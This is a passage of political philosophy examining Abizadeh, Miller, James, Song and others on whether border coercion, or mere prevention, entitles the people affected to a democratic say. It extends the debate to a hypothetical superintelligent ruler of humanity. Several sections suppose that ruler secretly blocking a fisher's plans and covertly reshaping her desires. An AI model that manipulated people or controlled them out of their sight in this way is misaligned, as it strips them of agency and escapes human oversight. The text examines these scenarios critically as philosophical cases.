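David Miller's reply, that border controls prevent people from entering without coercing them, has received the most attention. In *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders*, James (2021) thinks Miller disputes the wrong part of Abizadeh's argument. He considers armed guards who threaten to detain people plainly coercive, but doubts that everyone in the world is *subject to* their coercion.

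James thinks a Zambian is subject to US border law only when she takes steps towards entering the country, for example by applying for a visa. He compares this to cycling past a maximum-security prison in his town. When he taught in another such prison, he had to submit personal information in advance and go through metal detectors and pat-downs. The coercive apparatus of the prison in his town is no weaker while he rides past, but he doesn't think he is subject to it then. He also gives the example of a woman in Ontario who could travel to Colombia for an abortion that was legal at home but, when he wrote, a crime there. She would become subject to Colombia's abortion law when she arrived.

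The Colombian comparison is the weaker of the two, and Abizadeh had anticipated something like it. A reader had asked him whether a Nigerian law against gay sex coerces an American who has no interest in visiting Nigeria. He said no, because that law is directed at people in Nigeria, whereas a border law directly forbids people outside to enter. He accepts that a few other laws are also directed at people outside, such as the 1996 Helms–Burton Act, with which the United States threatened foreign companies that traded with Cuba, and he thinks those also need to be justified to foreigners.

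The prison comparison is harder to answer, since a prison does have rules for people outside it. Abizadeh could say that the cyclist is subject to those rules and that the state has already justified them to him through the ordinary democratic process. James rejects a similar answer that Abizadeh gave to Miller, on the grounds that the prison in the analogy stands for a state, which has no higher state to authorise it. But a prison with no state above it would be a private force that had fenced off land and would shoot intruders. It is far from obvious that such a force would owe its neighbours no justification until they tried to enter.

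James adds that a threat must be credible, and that nobody needs to dodge a fist swung miles away. But a border threat is different, because anyone who does what it forbids will be at the border, within reach of the guards, when she does it. The threat is therefore credible to people anywhere who know about it. His objection is more persuasive as a complaint about proportion. It seems strained to say that the United States is invading the independence of a Zambian farmer who never thinks about it. Even if James is right about her, much of the argument still holds, because he accepts that border law coerces the people who try to enter.

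A further difficulty arises if subjection means living under an authority, as Beckman holds. In *Legitimacy at sea. Authority and extraterritorial border controls* (2025), he argues that legitimate border control requires *de facto* authority, and that states may lack it over migrants they intercept in international waters. If so, a state's patrol boat can use force against people who aren't subject to that state's authority. Coercion would then give these migrants, whom Abizadeh's argument covers most clearly, a claim to inclusion in the demos that authority would not.

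### Objections to the first premise

James also doubts that coercion always requires a vote. If it did, Côte d'Ivoire would have to let French people help make its border law, including those who only want a cheap beach house or inexpensive plastic surgery. He finds this implausible, and proposes that a state owes democratic participation only to people who became subject to its coercion non-autonomously (roughly, without an adequate alternative) and whose subjection is indefinite.

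Long-term residents usually meet both conditions. French house-hunters meet neither, so James thinks the state owes them very little justification. Refugees at the border meet only the first, but he thinks the state owes them strong reasons that treat them as free and equal, and should give them a vote if they stay long.

Grading people's say, as Abizadeh suggests, makes the French case less troubling, because people for whom entry has little value would get the weakest rights. The condition about duration is also less clear than it looks, since an encounter with a border guard may last ten minutes but the law behind the guard can keep someone out for life. On the condition about autonomy, *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (Song 2012) considers the similar suggestion that would-be migrants can avoid a state's coercion by not migrating. Song points out that they cannot avoid the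 standing threat of it, and that most native-born citizens never consented to their state's power either.

James disagrees with Abizadeh more deeply about whether coercion is the right starting point. He follows the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who distinguishes political legitimacy, a moral justification for wielding power, from political authority, which also gives people a duty to obey. For Buchanan, a state earns legitimacy by protecting human rights and doing justice, and people have no right against being coerced to do what justice requires. On this view, borders need no vote to justify them, because they mark how far each state can protect people's rights. Democracy comes later, once a state exists and has the institutions for it.

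Wellman, in *The Democratic Case for Open Borders*, examines whether political coercion is legitimate only if everyone it coerces shares democratic control over it. He also considers whether freedom of association lets citizens refuse to associate with newcomers, much as a person may decline a marriage proposal. Abizadeh, in *The Democratic Legitimacy of Border Coercion*, replies that this freedom protects people from being forced into an association but doesn't entitle them to use force against others to avoid unwelcome company. Appealing to this freedom also means assuming that only citizens have the right to decide.

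One could accept every step of the argument and still deny that it matters morally, because enforcing an undemocratic border regime may not be wrong or violate anybody's rights. Abizadeh partly concedes this by allowing that coercion can sometimes be legitimate without being *democratically* legitimate. He argues that the lack of democratic legitimacy creates "dynamic duties", obligations to make democratic justification possible in the future. For example, a state that turns away a carrier of a deadly disease may be right to do so today, but would still have to work towards institutions in which foreigners could contest its quarantine rules. This is considerably weaker than the claim that undemocratic borders are impermissible, but it still places substantial obligations on states.

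### The problem of size

Song objects to the unbounded demos because she thinks democracy requires political equality as well as a procedure for deciding things. Political equality includes equal rights and a real opportunity for each person to influence decisions. She argues that it depends on solidarity, since better-off people will not support redistribution or listen to opponents without some concern for the other members of the demos. She thinks these conditions are hard to meet in a state and would be much harder to meet globally. A principle based on coercion also produces a different demos for each decision, so representatives wouldn't know in advance whom they answered to.

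Song's evidence on size is mixed. Voter turnout is highest in small countries such as Malta, but it differs mainly between very small countries and all the rest, so it is weak evidence about the step from India to the whole world. She also cites statistical work in which larger countries do slightly better on some indices of democracy. She reasonably distrusts one of those indices, which rates Switzerland as fully democratic from the 1840s, generations before Swiss women could vote. Her doubt weakens the case for optimism about size, though it is little reason to think that size harms democracy.

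Song also considers giving foreigners some voice but less than an equal one. She doubts that this takes the coercion principle seriously enough. Even if people may end up with different rights of participation, she says, the principle seems to require that everyone subject to coercion has an equal "meta-right" to share in deciding how much say each person gets.

### When nobody is on the other side

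If the superintelligent ruler had replaced the world's states, there would be no foreigners for its border controls to keep out, and the second premise, as Abizadeh wrote it, would no longer apply to anyone. A simpler premise could replace it, namely that the ruler exercises coercive power over every living person. Combined with the first premise, this implies that the ruler owes every living person a democratic justification. The argument would no longer need the disputed claim that a border coerces people who never approach it.

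Several critics of the original argument would have to accept this conclusion. James objected that border laws don't reach people who stay at home, but the ruler reaches everyone at home. He reserved the vote for people whose subjection is non-autonomous and indefinite, which is true of the whole population when no one can leave. He also says, following Buchanan, that a global demos is unnecessary until a global state exists, and that a global state would have to become a democracy. Buchanan's reason for accepting borders no longer applies either, because the ruler's ability to protect people's rights has no territorial limit.

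Under a single ruler, Song's concern that the demos would change from one decision to the next no longer applies, at least for decisions that bind everyone, but her concern about its size is as serious as it can be. In a world of states, she could address that concern by recommending smaller demoi, each with its own government. Here, a smaller demos would only reduce the number of people to whom the ruler answers, while the ruler would still govern everyone. Her reasons therefore count against having such a ruler and don't justify consulting fewer people.

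The unstated premise matters much less here, because someone who reads "everyone" as "every member" can agree that the ruler's whole population should be members. Only Mouffe's stronger view, that a demos must have an exterior, still conflicts with Abizadeh's. If she were right, humanity could not form a demos, and a ruler that wanted to follow humanity's democratic choice would have no such choice to follow.

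The ruler may not always use coercion. A ruler that publishes laws and backs them with force clearly coerces people. The ruler that closed the Silesian mines without any law communicated nothing, so it made no coercive threat. Stopping the supply of spare parts deprived the miner of a possibility he would otherwise have had, which meets Abizadeh's necessary condition for a coercive act. But it involved no physical force, and Abizadeh leaves open whether such acts count without it. Raz's third condition gives some reason to count them, since it also rules out subjection through manipulation. Abizadeh says he limited his argument to coercion for methodological reasons, and that other forms of political power need justifying too. He would need to extend the argument to those forms for it to cover this ruler.

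The ruler's good intentions don't satisfy its obligation to the people it rules. Abizadeh considers citizens who have the power to close their border but leave it open out of kindness. Foreigners would get what they are due, but only "thanks to the goodness of citizens' hearts", and he thinks democracy requires that they have a right to participate. The superintelligent ruler follows humanity's choice because it wants to. If it could stop whenever it wanted something else, people would have influence only by its permission.

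Suppose the ruler governs everyone but consults only some people. It might send every question to people's phones and treat the replies as humanity's choice. A herder in northern Kenya without a phone would be bound by the results but have no say in them. The ruler's decision about how to collect replies would be an exercise of power over her that also excluded her, even if nobody intended to exclude her. This is the externality problem again, caused here by an electoral roll. The same problem would arise if the ruler consulted only the citizens of former democracies, or only people who had passed a test.

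The herder is worse off than a foreigner outside a closed border. The foreigner lives mostly under another government, in which she may have a vote, while the herder has only this ruler, which decides everything else as well. The herder's exclusion is also easier to avoid. A civic border between states must leave some people out, but the ruler's roll could include every living person. If it doesn't, the ruler cannot defend the omission, as a state might, by saying that any democracy has to draw a line somewhere.

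The problem can also recur at regional borders. If the ruler lets one region close itself to newcomers and enforces the closure, the people turned away are subject to that rule. On Abizadeh's view, the region may control its own border if everyone has had a say in delegating that control. If only the region's residents were consulted, the people turned away would be in the same position as C outside the state of D and E, subject to a border they had no say in.

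Even when everyone who should have a say is included, there is still the question of how much say each person should have. Grading people's say by how much coercion limits their options offers an answer to the dispute about the miner and the dentist. If the ruler bans coal mining by law, it threatens both with force, so both should have a say. The miner should have more, because the ban may leave him without an adequate range of options, while the dentist loses nothing she wanted. We can include both and give the miner more say without treating subjection as merely one more way of being affected.

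Someone still has to set the weights, and the ruler cannot simply calculate them, because Abizadeh insists that no one may legitimately decide which options are valuable to whom without hearing from the people concerned. Song's meta-right would give everyone an equal part in setting them. In the invented vote on cooling the planet, however, the five billion people who each gain a little could use their equal part to reject any weighting that favoured the three billion who would lose twice as much. Abizadeh's condition of freedom and equality forbids an entrenched majority from imposing its will without giving reasons, so the five billion would at least have to defend equal weights to the three billion. He leaves the question of what should happen if the three billion are not persuaded for a theory of political equality to settle.

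## Miller's reply that prevention is not coercion

Miller (2010), in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive*, rejected Abizadeh's premise that border controls coerce foreigners. He argued that keeping someone out of a country restricts her freedom but is prevention rather than coercion, and that prevention need not undermine her autonomy. In his view, a state should still have reasons for its border controls, but it needn't let the people it keeps out take part in deciding what those controls are.

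For existing states, some of this dispute is about how to use a word, since border guards carry guns whether we call what they do coercion or prevention. The distinction matters more under a superintelligent ruler. A ruler that can make an act impossible rarely has to threaten anyone, so if prevention gives people no claim to a say, such a ruler could govern almost everything without owing anyone a say.

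### What Miller means by prevention

Miller argues that prevention is not coercion. He considers a mugger who holds a knife to a woman and demands her cash a clear case of coercion, because the mugger forces her into one fairly specific action by threatening something terrible if she refuses. Prevention forces someone not to do one fairly specific thing and leaves her other options open. *The Debate of Immigration* (Nguyen 2014) sets out the distinction in detail and notes Miller's concession that prevention comes closer to coercion as it rules out more alternatives.

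Miller's purest example of prevention is a state that surrounds itself with a barrier nobody can cross without permission. Nobody threatens the travellers who reach it. The barrier just blocks their path, as a cliff might, and Miller doubts that this coerces them.

Miller also gives three examples from outside immigration. In the first, Peter asks Jane to dinner at a Thai restaurant, and Jane says she will go to any restaurant except a Thai one. If Peter insists on Thai food, he will have to go without her, but he can still take her to any other restaurant in town. It would be silly to say he has lost his independence. Miller concludes that ruling out one course of action doesn't by itself subject a person to someone else's will.

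In Miller's next example, an obnoxious neighbour keeps trying to get into his house. Miller shuts the door, warns him that he will call the police, and eventually does. Miller accepts that the police coerce the neighbour when they remove him. But he denies that he coerced the neighbour by refusing to let him in, since the neighbour could do anything else he liked. He adds that a person in the neighbour's position doesn't necessarily have a right to be included in the institution that keeps him out.

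The last example is a landowner on a remote Scottish island who threatens to have anyone who lands there shot. On Abizadeh's definition, everyone who hears and believes the threat is subject to coercion, even people who would never think of going. Miller calls this hypothetical coercion, meaning that they would face coercion only if they chose a particular action. As Nguyen quotes him, coercion that is "purely hypothetical is not destructive of autonomy". Miller points out that most such threats concern things we would never consider doing.

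Of the three examples, the neighbour most resembles a migrant at a closed border, because only he both wants to get in and faces force if he tries. Jane uses no force, and the landowner threatens force but hardly anyone wants to visit his island.

Miller returned to the distinction in *Strangers in Our Midst* (2016). Mendoza's *Crimmigration and the Ethics of Migration* quotes him as saying there that immigration authorities "are not trying to direct" an excluded migrant's life, although they may frustrate the migrant's wishes. Miller accepts that officials coerce migrants when they enforce a closed border by handcuffing them, putting them on planes or turning their boats around, but he claims that closing the border is not in itself coercive.

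### Avoidable threats

Abizadeh replied by changing the restaurant example. Suppose Jane credibly threatens to kill Peter, or lock him up, if he goes to the Thai restaurant. He can still eat anywhere else, so on Miller's test she has only prevented him from doing one thing. Abizadeh finds this very hard to believe. He thinks the original example seemed innocent because Jane didn't threaten force, and the threat of overwhelming force is much of why people worry about state coercion.

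He thinks Miller has repeated a mistake made by the economist Friedrich Hayek. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), Hayek argued that a law does not coerce people if it is general and impartial, if they know the penalties in advance, and if they can avoid breaking it. On this view, a tax coerces people because they can't avoid the demand to pay, but a law against murder does not, because they can avoid its penalties by not killing anyone. Ronald Hamowy, one of Hayek's libertarian critics, pointed out that a threat to kill someone for buying from a particular shopkeeper would not be coercive either, provided that the person could shop elsewhere.

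Abizadeh traces the mistake to an ambiguity about what a person avoids by obeying a law. She avoids the prison sentence but not the threat of prison, and that threat may be why she obeyed. Miller had made the same point himself in *Market, State and Community* (1989), where he wrote that Hayek confused coercion with the sanctions for disobedience. He said then that if I change my behaviour because of a threat, that is the most straightforward evidence that it has coerced me.

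The earlier passage is awkward for Miller, but it doesn't refute everything he said in 2010. It concerns people who change their behaviour because of a threat. Someone who never wanted to land on the Scottish island hasn't changed her behaviour, so Miller could consistently say that the threat coerces would-be visitors but no one else. That would still be a substantial concession, because a border law changes the behaviour of the would-be migrants it deters.

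### The contented servant

Abizadeh imagines a happy servant to show that a threat can matter even to people it doesn't deter. Her enlightened master gives her an adequate range of valuable options, and she values his protection and doesn't want to leave. But if she tried to leave, he would punish her physically. Abizadeh thinks she is plainly subject to his will, however content she is and however many options she has. He cites Isaiah Berlin, who observed that if only obstacles to what we actually want made us less free, we could become freer by wanting less.

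Miller might answer that we can easily imagine the servant changing her mind, whereas few of us will ever develop an interest in a remote Scottish island. Abizadeh replies that he is no more likely to develop an interest in murder, yet Canada's law against murder still threatens him with life imprisonment, and he thinks it needs a democratic justification. His reply relies less on the idea that the law invades his independence than on the conviction that citizens should have a say in their criminal law.

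James finds Abizadeh's reply to Miller convincing, but uses the servant example to restate his own doubt about how far a border law reaches. He adds a second master, who would turn the servant away if she came to his door, and denies that she is subject to him while she still lives with the first. There is no counterpart to the second master under the superintelligent ruler, because everyone already lives under that one ruler.

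### Standing ready to use force

Abizadeh answers the neighbour example by distinguishing between applying a law and making it. A homeowner doesn't have to hold a vote before shutting his door, because the Canadian Criminal Code already lets him use force against intruders. Abizadeh thinks the democratic requirement applies to the code, and that the people subject to it should be able to help make it. Nguyen objects that this misses Miller's point that the homeowner's privacy might justify keeping the neighbour out without giving him a say. But the homeowner's claim to privacy depends on his owning the house, and the neighbour is also subject to the rules that establish that ownership.

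If prevention needs no democratic justification, laws against murder, assault and theft need none, although a tax does. Abizadeh calls this a "straightforward abandonment of democratic theory" and can hardly believe that Miller, a committed democrat, intends it. Miller's best response is probably to consider laws together rather than one at a time. A citizen pays taxes, perhaps serves on juries, and obeys thousands of prohibitions, and together these could give her a claim to a vote even if the murder law alone would not. This fits Miller's later view that the standard case of subjection is living under a whole set of laws. It would also let him say that a foreigner who encounters only the border law has no such claim, but the distinction between coercion and prevention would then no longer determine who gets a say.

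Abizadeh also describes a kind of coercion that requires neither threats nor the actual use of force. Section 25 of the Canadian code authorises officers to use as much force as they need to enforce the law, and the police are ready to do so. Following the philosopher Philip Pettit, Abizadeh calls this readiness "invigilation" and argues that everyone under it is subject to coercion. Unlike a threat, invigilation can be secret. He thinks that a secret order authorising force against a woman subjects her to coercion as much as a published law would.

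A state needs officials to keep watch in this way, but the superintelligent ruler could watch everyone at once by itself. Abizadeh's account therefore covers people whom the ruler has never threatened or touched. The account may not cover the idle ruler, which keeps its power but currently leaves everyone alone. Invigilation requires a disposition to use force under certain conditions. A ruler with no plans to stop anyone from doing anything has no such disposition, though it could acquire one tomorrow.

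### What follows from calling it prevention

Mendoza worries mainly about how governments can use Miller's distinction. In his version of the mugging, I put a gun to your head and tell you not to touch my wallet. On Miller's account I have only prevented you from doing something, since you can walk away with your life. Since 1994 the United States has followed a border strategy called "prevention through deterrence", which aims to make illegal entry so difficult and dangerous that people will not try it. Mendoza cites the migration scholar Wayne Cornelius, who counted at least 3,218 deaths among people trying to cross from Mexico between 1995 and 2004. On Mendoza's reading, Miller would regret these deaths but would have to classify the strategy as prevention, because the government forced nobody into the desert and people could have stayed where they were.

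Miller has a stronger objection than this suggests, because staying at home is not an adequate option for everyone, and he accepts that prevention approaches coercion when people have no adequate alternatives. But the example still shows that a government can control people in ways that seriously harm them while leaving the final choice to them.

Mendoza also compares Miller's distinction with one in American law. In *Wong Wing v. United States* (1896), the Supreme Court considered a law that let the government sentence a Chinese man to sixty days' hard labour and then deport him, without a jury trial. The Court found the hard labour unconstitutional without a trial, because it took away his liberty, but treated deportation as an administrative matter. Under this approach, people get a jury and a lawyer when they face what counts as coercion, but may get neither when they face removal. Mendoza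 argues that courts should treat deportation and immigration detention as coercive and give people the same protections as citizens facing criminal charges. A superintelligent ruler that used Miller's classification could deny most people these protections, because it would hardly ever do anything that counted as coercion.

In *Dangerous Daydreams* (Blog of the APA, 2024), the political theorist Edward Hall criticises the example of the impassable barrier. He grants that such a barrier might not be coercive, but he thinks Miller is wrong to move from this example to the claim that closing borders is "properly understood as preventative", because most of what states do to close their borders is coercive. This is a good objection to an account of existing borders. It has much less force here, because impassable barriers are rare among states but could be the superintelligent ruler's ordinary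 way of governing.

Hall also draws on Mendoza's earlier remark that a state can limit its enforcement to acceptable methods and tolerate some unauthorised entry. Hall goes further and thinks we should hope for some non-compliance, because a state can achieve full compliance only by unacceptable methods. The superintelligent ruler might achieve full compliance without any visible cruelty. We would then have to either find a different reason to object to it or accept that nothing is wrong with it.

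### Rule by technical design

Shortly before Christmas 2018, someone saw an unauthorised drone near London's Gatwick airport, and the airport closed for two days. Some people called for stricter rules, and the government responded by extending the no-fly zone around airports to three miles and promising the police new powers. Others hoped for a technology that would make it impossible to fly a drone near an airport. Brownsword (2019), in *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented*, uses the incident to distinguish regulating people by rules, which concern what they *ought* to do, from regulating them by the hardest technological measures, which determine only what they *can* do.

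Brownsword calls the second approach technological management. Lucy (2024), in *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency*, notes that it is not new, since fences, safes and vehicle immobilisers all work this way. He thinks networked computers could make it ubiquitous, and that people might not be aware of it.

Lucy contrasts this with law, which works by giving people reasons. A law is addressed to people who can understand a rule, think about it and change what they do. It would be pointless for Lucy to order the trees in his garden to drop their leaves on 14 October. A fence requires none of these capacities and stops sheep as well as people. Lucy concludes that a move from law to technological management would reduce human agency in the world.

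If he is right, counting people's options misses something, because a person might have plenty of good options but very few occasions to decide whether to follow a rule. Losing those occasions isn't always regrettable. Nobody thinks that an immobiliser wrongs a car thief by taking away his choice about whether to steal the car. The loss matters more when people reasonably disagree about a rule and some would have been willing to break it openly.

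Suppose the superintelligent ruler wants to keep a Newfoundland skipper from fishing on a particular bank in the Atlantic. It could do this in at least four ways:

- **A criminal law:** it publishes a ban and threatens her with prison.
- **A locked door:** it puts a barrier around the bank that no boat can get through, and tells her so.
- **A silent block:** whenever she sets a course for the bank, her engine fails or the harbour office loses her papers. She puts it down to bad luck.
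- **An altered desire:** over several months it adjusts what she reads and hears until she no longer wants to fish there. She believes that she changed her own mind.

If she has other good places to fish, the law, the barrier and the silent block all count as prevention under Miller's distinction, because each stops her from doing one thing. It makes no difference that she doesn't know about the silent block. The altered desire isn't even prevention, since nothing would stop her from going to the bank.

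For Abizadeh, the criminal law is a coercive threat. The barrier is a coercive act because, like Miller's impassable wall, it restricts where a person's body can move. The silent block is also a coercive act when the ruler cuts her engine. It may not be one when the ruler loses her papers, because this involves no physical force, just as closing the Silesian mines did not. The altered desire involves neither a threat nor force, unless the ruler acts on her body, for instance by drugging her.

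Another tradition considers prevention a more serious interference than coercion, the reverse of Miller's ranking. Garnett (2022), in *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty*, describes a view that goes back to Thomas Hobbes, on which liberty requires only the absence of physical prevention. On this view, the barrier takes away a freedom that the criminal law leaves in place until someone enforces it. Under the law alone, the skipper can still fish on the bank and argue at her trial that the ban is unjust. If nobody can get past the barrier, nobody will be tried for breaking the ban, so nobody will challenge it in that way.

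Miller and Abizadeh may be able to agree that the silent block is wrong. Before turning to democracy, Abizadeh says the rule of law lets a state use force only under public, general, standing laws that it applies impartially. He doesn't list this principle among the claims that Miller rejects. A hidden block on her engine violates it, regardless of who should have had a vote on fishing.

It is less clear how the rule of law applies to the barrier. Brownsword (2016), in *Technological management and the rule of law*, asks whether the legal philosopher Lon Fuller's principles of legality can apply to an environment managed by technology rather than rules. On Lucy's list, these principles require laws to be public, clear, general, fairly constant, consistent with one another, possible to obey, not retrospective, and enforced as written. The ruler could satisfy several of them by publishing an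 accurate list of everything it blocks. The requirement that laws be possible to obey becomes trivial, however, because people can't disobey. Publishing the list would still be better than blocking things silently, since people could at least plan around the blocks and complain about them.

### Changing what people want

Publicity would affect the altered desire differently, because the skipper might start wanting to fish on the bank again if she found out what the ruler had done. The method may therefore depend on her not knowing. Brownsword distinguishes between technological measures external to people and measures internal to them, and altering her desire is an internal measure.

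Altered desires are also a serious problem for Miller's test. Abizadeh observes in a note that when a person's values change, options she already had may become valuable to her. The ruler could therefore remove most of the options people now want and then make them content with the rest. If only an adequate range of valuable options mattered, these people would have lost nothing that should worry us. Abizadeh accepts that changing people's preferences can make their range of options adequate, but denies that it can restore their independence.

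Miller could reply that manipulation also violates independence, as Raz's account of autonomy states. But he can say this only if independence requires more than having enough options. Abizadeh accuses him of effectively treating the two as the same, because Miller seems to think that a threat leaves a person's independence intact as long as she has enough options left. If manipulation can violate the skipper's independence when she has plenty of places to fish, a death threat can presumably violate Peter's when he has plenty of places to eat.

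A test based on people's plans would avoid some of this difficulty. Miglino (2021) proposes that coercion gives someone a right to inclusion if and only if it interferes with her ability to define and pursue her own life plan. He describes a life plan as a set of long-term projects that a person defines and can keep revising. If the ruler chose the skipper's new projects for her, she didn't define them, even if she now pursues them happily. Miglino's test is about coercion, but the idea of defining one's own plan gives a clear reason to extend it to manipulation. Someone the ruler threatens over a thing she never planned to do would have no claim under the test.

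### Running out of options

Miller's argument about borders relies on people having other places to go. Japan can turn someone away without ruining her life because she may have good options in her own country or a third one. If the superintelligent ruler closes an option everywhere, no other country can offer it.

His test can still give the wrong answer if we apply it to one rule at a time. Suppose a woman has a thousand acceptable ways to earn a living and the ruler makes one of them impossible each day. No single removal seems to make much difference, but in less than three years she has no acceptable way left. Each removal looked like prevention, but together they are as bad as anything the mugger did. Miller's test is more plausible if we apply it to everything the ruler blocks as a whole, and a ruler that controlled enough of life would then be coercing everyone.

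The ruler would also coerce everyone if it required each person to do something specific, such as pay a tax or report their location. This fits even Miller's narrow definition of coercion if the ruler announces a penalty for refusing. Miller's test would therefore include the entire population under a ruler that governs as much as a modern state does. If the ruler only took options away, the test might include people unevenly. Nguyen points out that what counts as an adequate range of options differs from person to person, so a skipper with no other trade could have a claim before a pensioner did.

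Miller and Abizadeh still disagree about a ruler that demands nothing from anyone and makes only two things impossible: murder, and building weapons that could kill millions. This ruler leaves people with ample options, and nearly everyone can still do everything they want. On Miller's distinction this is prevention, and it gives people no right to take part in the decision. He can't appeal to the large body of laws that citizens live under, because this ruler doesn't impose one. For Abizadeh, all of humanity is in the position of the happy servant. He suggests that when the people subject to a law have justified it democratically, this may overcome the presumption that its threat of force invades their independence, so he wouldn't conclude that the ruler must allow murder.

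Miller's side may look stronger, since hardly anyone wants murder to be possible. *Coercion, Prevention and the Nature of Autonomy* (2010), an unsigned blog post, gives another reason for it. The post argues that Miller and Abizadeh both wrongly treat coercion as an intrusion that needs special justification. For Immanuel Kant, an action is right if it can coexist with everyone's freedom under a universal law, and coercion is part of what makes that shared freedom possible. A Kantian could therefore say that stopping a murderer does not take away anything he had a right to.

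But people disagree about what counts as murder. Some would include helping a dying patient end her life, and others would not. If a state makes this a crime, a doctor can do it anyway, and a jury may refuse to convict him. The superintelligent ruler has to decide in advance, for every doctor in the world, whether such help will be possible. It has to make similar decisions about self-defence, and about research that could produce either a vaccine or a weapon. Even this very limited ruler would be settling moral disputes for everyone, which is a good reason to give them a say.

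Miller could agree, because he thinks a vote helps protect people against domination, and this ruler could block something else tomorrow. But if that is why people should have a say, their claim comes from the ruler's power over them, and it doesn't matter whether the ruler coerces them or merely prevents them from acting.

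## What the possibility of leaving contributes

If people's claim to a say comes from a ruler's power over them, it should matter whether they can escape that power by leaving. Philosophers and economists have drawn different conclusions from the possibility of leaving. Some treat a person who stays as having consented to the government. Others think governments behave better when they risk losing people. Leaving also gives people refuge from a government that mistreats them. It can do this without consent or pressure on the government, since a refugee may escape a regime that she never consented to and that is glad to see her go.

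### Consent by staying

Locke (1689) held in *Second Treatise of Government* that only a person's own consent can subject him to a government. Since few people expressly agree to be governed, he argued that someone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or merely travels on its highways tacitly consents to obey its laws for as long as he does so. A landowner who has given only tacit consent can sell his land and join another commonwealth, or start a new one on land that nobody possesses. Express consent, by contrast, normally binds a person for life.

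Locke's account of tacit consent assumes an outside, either another state or empty land. He cited the existence of many states as evidence that people are free to leave the governments they were born under. If they weren't, he thought, the world would have remained "one universal monarchy". Locke also distinguished obeying a government from belonging to it, and said that foreigners could live under one all their lives without becoming members. So even if staying counted as consent to obey, it wouldn't determine who belongs to the demos.

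Hume gave the best-known reply in *Of the Original Contract*. He asked whether a peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has a free choice to leave his country. We might as well say, he argued, that a man consents to the authority of a ship's master by staying on board, even though he was carried aboard asleep and would drown if he left.

Hume also pointed out that most people believe they owe allegiance by birth, so they don't think of staying as a choice. Some rulers had also forbidden people to leave. Under the emperor Tiberius, the Romans treated a knight's attempt to flee to the Parthians as a crime, and the Muscovites once banned all travel on pain of death. Hume thought a prince could reasonably stop his people from emigrating if he feared his kingdom would empty, and that he wouldn't lose their allegiance by doing so. A democrat may well disagree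 about the prince, but anyone who shares Hume's judgement must accept that the duty to obey never depended on being free to leave.

Hume allowed one good example of tacit consent, a foreigner who knows a country's ruler and laws before settling there. Most states have some residents like this. The superintelligent ruler would have none, because nobody could arrive from anywhere else.

Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, agreed that residence isn't consent under present arrangements, but asked whether a state could make it so. Silence sometimes counts as consent. *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation* takes an example from Simmons's earlier article, in which a company chairman announces that next week's board meeting will be on Tuesday at 8 a.m. and asks for objections. If nobody speaks, the board members have agreed, provided that they understand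 what he is asking, have a reasonable time to object and know when that time ends. Objecting must also be fairly easy and must not have extremely bad consequences for the objector. If board members had to cut off an arm to object, their silence wouldn't count as consent.

Most residents of a state never face a formal choice between staying and leaving, but in Plato's *Crito* the Laws of Athens claim to have offered one. Any Athenian who reached adulthood and disliked what he saw of the city could take his property and go to a colony or a foreign country. The philosopher Joseph Tussman thought that such a choice would make residence a sign of consent, even if emigrating was unpleasant. Simmons replied that emigrating can be much worse than unpleasant. A state could help poor people with the cost of moving, but they would still have to leave home, family and friends behind. He concluded that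 perhaps no such procedure could be fair enough for residence to count as consent.

In *Controlling Immigration in the Name of Self-Determination*, Miller relies on similar facts to explain why a state may not deport settled residents. People form relationships and pursue projects in a particular place, so they have a strong interest in being able to stay there. This is a problem for the argument from tacit consent, because the more a person's life depends on where she lives, the stronger her right to remain and the weaker the evidence her staying provides about whether she accepts the government.

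If Simmons is right, living in a state doesn't usually count as consent even when its borders are open, so the lack of an exit may weaken the ruler's claim to consent less than one would expect. The ruler still couldn't obtain consent just by asking for it. Suppose it sends everyone a message on their eighteenth birthday asking whether they agree to its rule. If it treats those who refuse exactly like those who agree, the answer makes no difference to its power over them. If it treats those who refuse worse, many people will agree out of fear. A patient can validly consent to the only treatment for her illness because the surgeon has to stop if she says no.

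### Leaving as pressure

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman asked how people respond when a firm, organisation or state gets worse, not whether leaving creates obligations. They can leave ("exit") or complain ("voice"), and complaints can range from faint grumbling to violent protest. Milton Friedman had proposed school vouchers partly so that parents could express their views directly by withdrawing their children from a school. Hirschman remarked that someone with less training in economics might think the direct way to express a view is to state it.

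Exit can improve an organisation that needs the people who leave. But Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's state railway kept performing badly even though lorries competed with it for long-distance freight. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, and public money protected the railway from the loss of revenue. Without competitors, the railway might have faced more pressure to improve, because those customers would have stayed and complained.

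Rulers can exploit the same effect. Latin American governments had long encouraged their opponents to go into voluntary exile, and Hirschman suggested that the region's generous practice of asylum could almost be considered a "conspiracy in restraint of voice". Asylum might save the exile's life while making things easier for the government she had opposed.

Exit doesn't always weaken voice, as Hirschman acknowledged in a 1993 article on East Germany. In 1989, thousands of East Germans left through Hungary, and their departure helped prompt others to protest. Some of the protesters chanted that they were staying. The exit showed those who remained how widespread the discontent was and how vulnerable the government had become.

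The pressure that exit puts on a government also depends on who can leave. William Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder (2017) built a formal model of Hirschman's idea in which a government gives way only if it needs a citizen's support and the citizen has a credible alternative. Their example is the Wallenberg family, which controlled a large part of the Swedish stock market. Even Social Democratic governments kept taxes on invested capital low, because the family could have moved its money abroad. A nurse who couldn't afford to emigrate had no such influence over her taxes.

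This suggests that exit might put little pressure on a superintelligent ruler even if people had somewhere to go. A state that loses half its workers will struggle to pay its soldiers, but a ruler that runs its own factories and enforces its own decisions may not need workers, taxpayers or soldiers. If a million people moved to a colony beyond its power, it might lose nothing it needed.

The ruler imagined here would still care if people left, because it means to follow humanity's choice. But it would treat the departures as information, and not very good information, since a million of them would show that something was wrong without showing what. People could tell the ruler much more by explaining their complaints.

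Having no exit might make people complain more effectively. Rich parents who can't move their children to a private school have a reason to campaign for better public ones, and the same might be true when nobody can buy their way out of the ruler's decisions. But Brian Barry, an early critic of Hirschman, showed that leaving and speaking are separate decisions, so people who can't leave may just stay silent. Protesters can sometimes bring down a government, but people under the ruler can't remove it, so their complaints work only if the ruler is willing to listen.

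### Exit and domination

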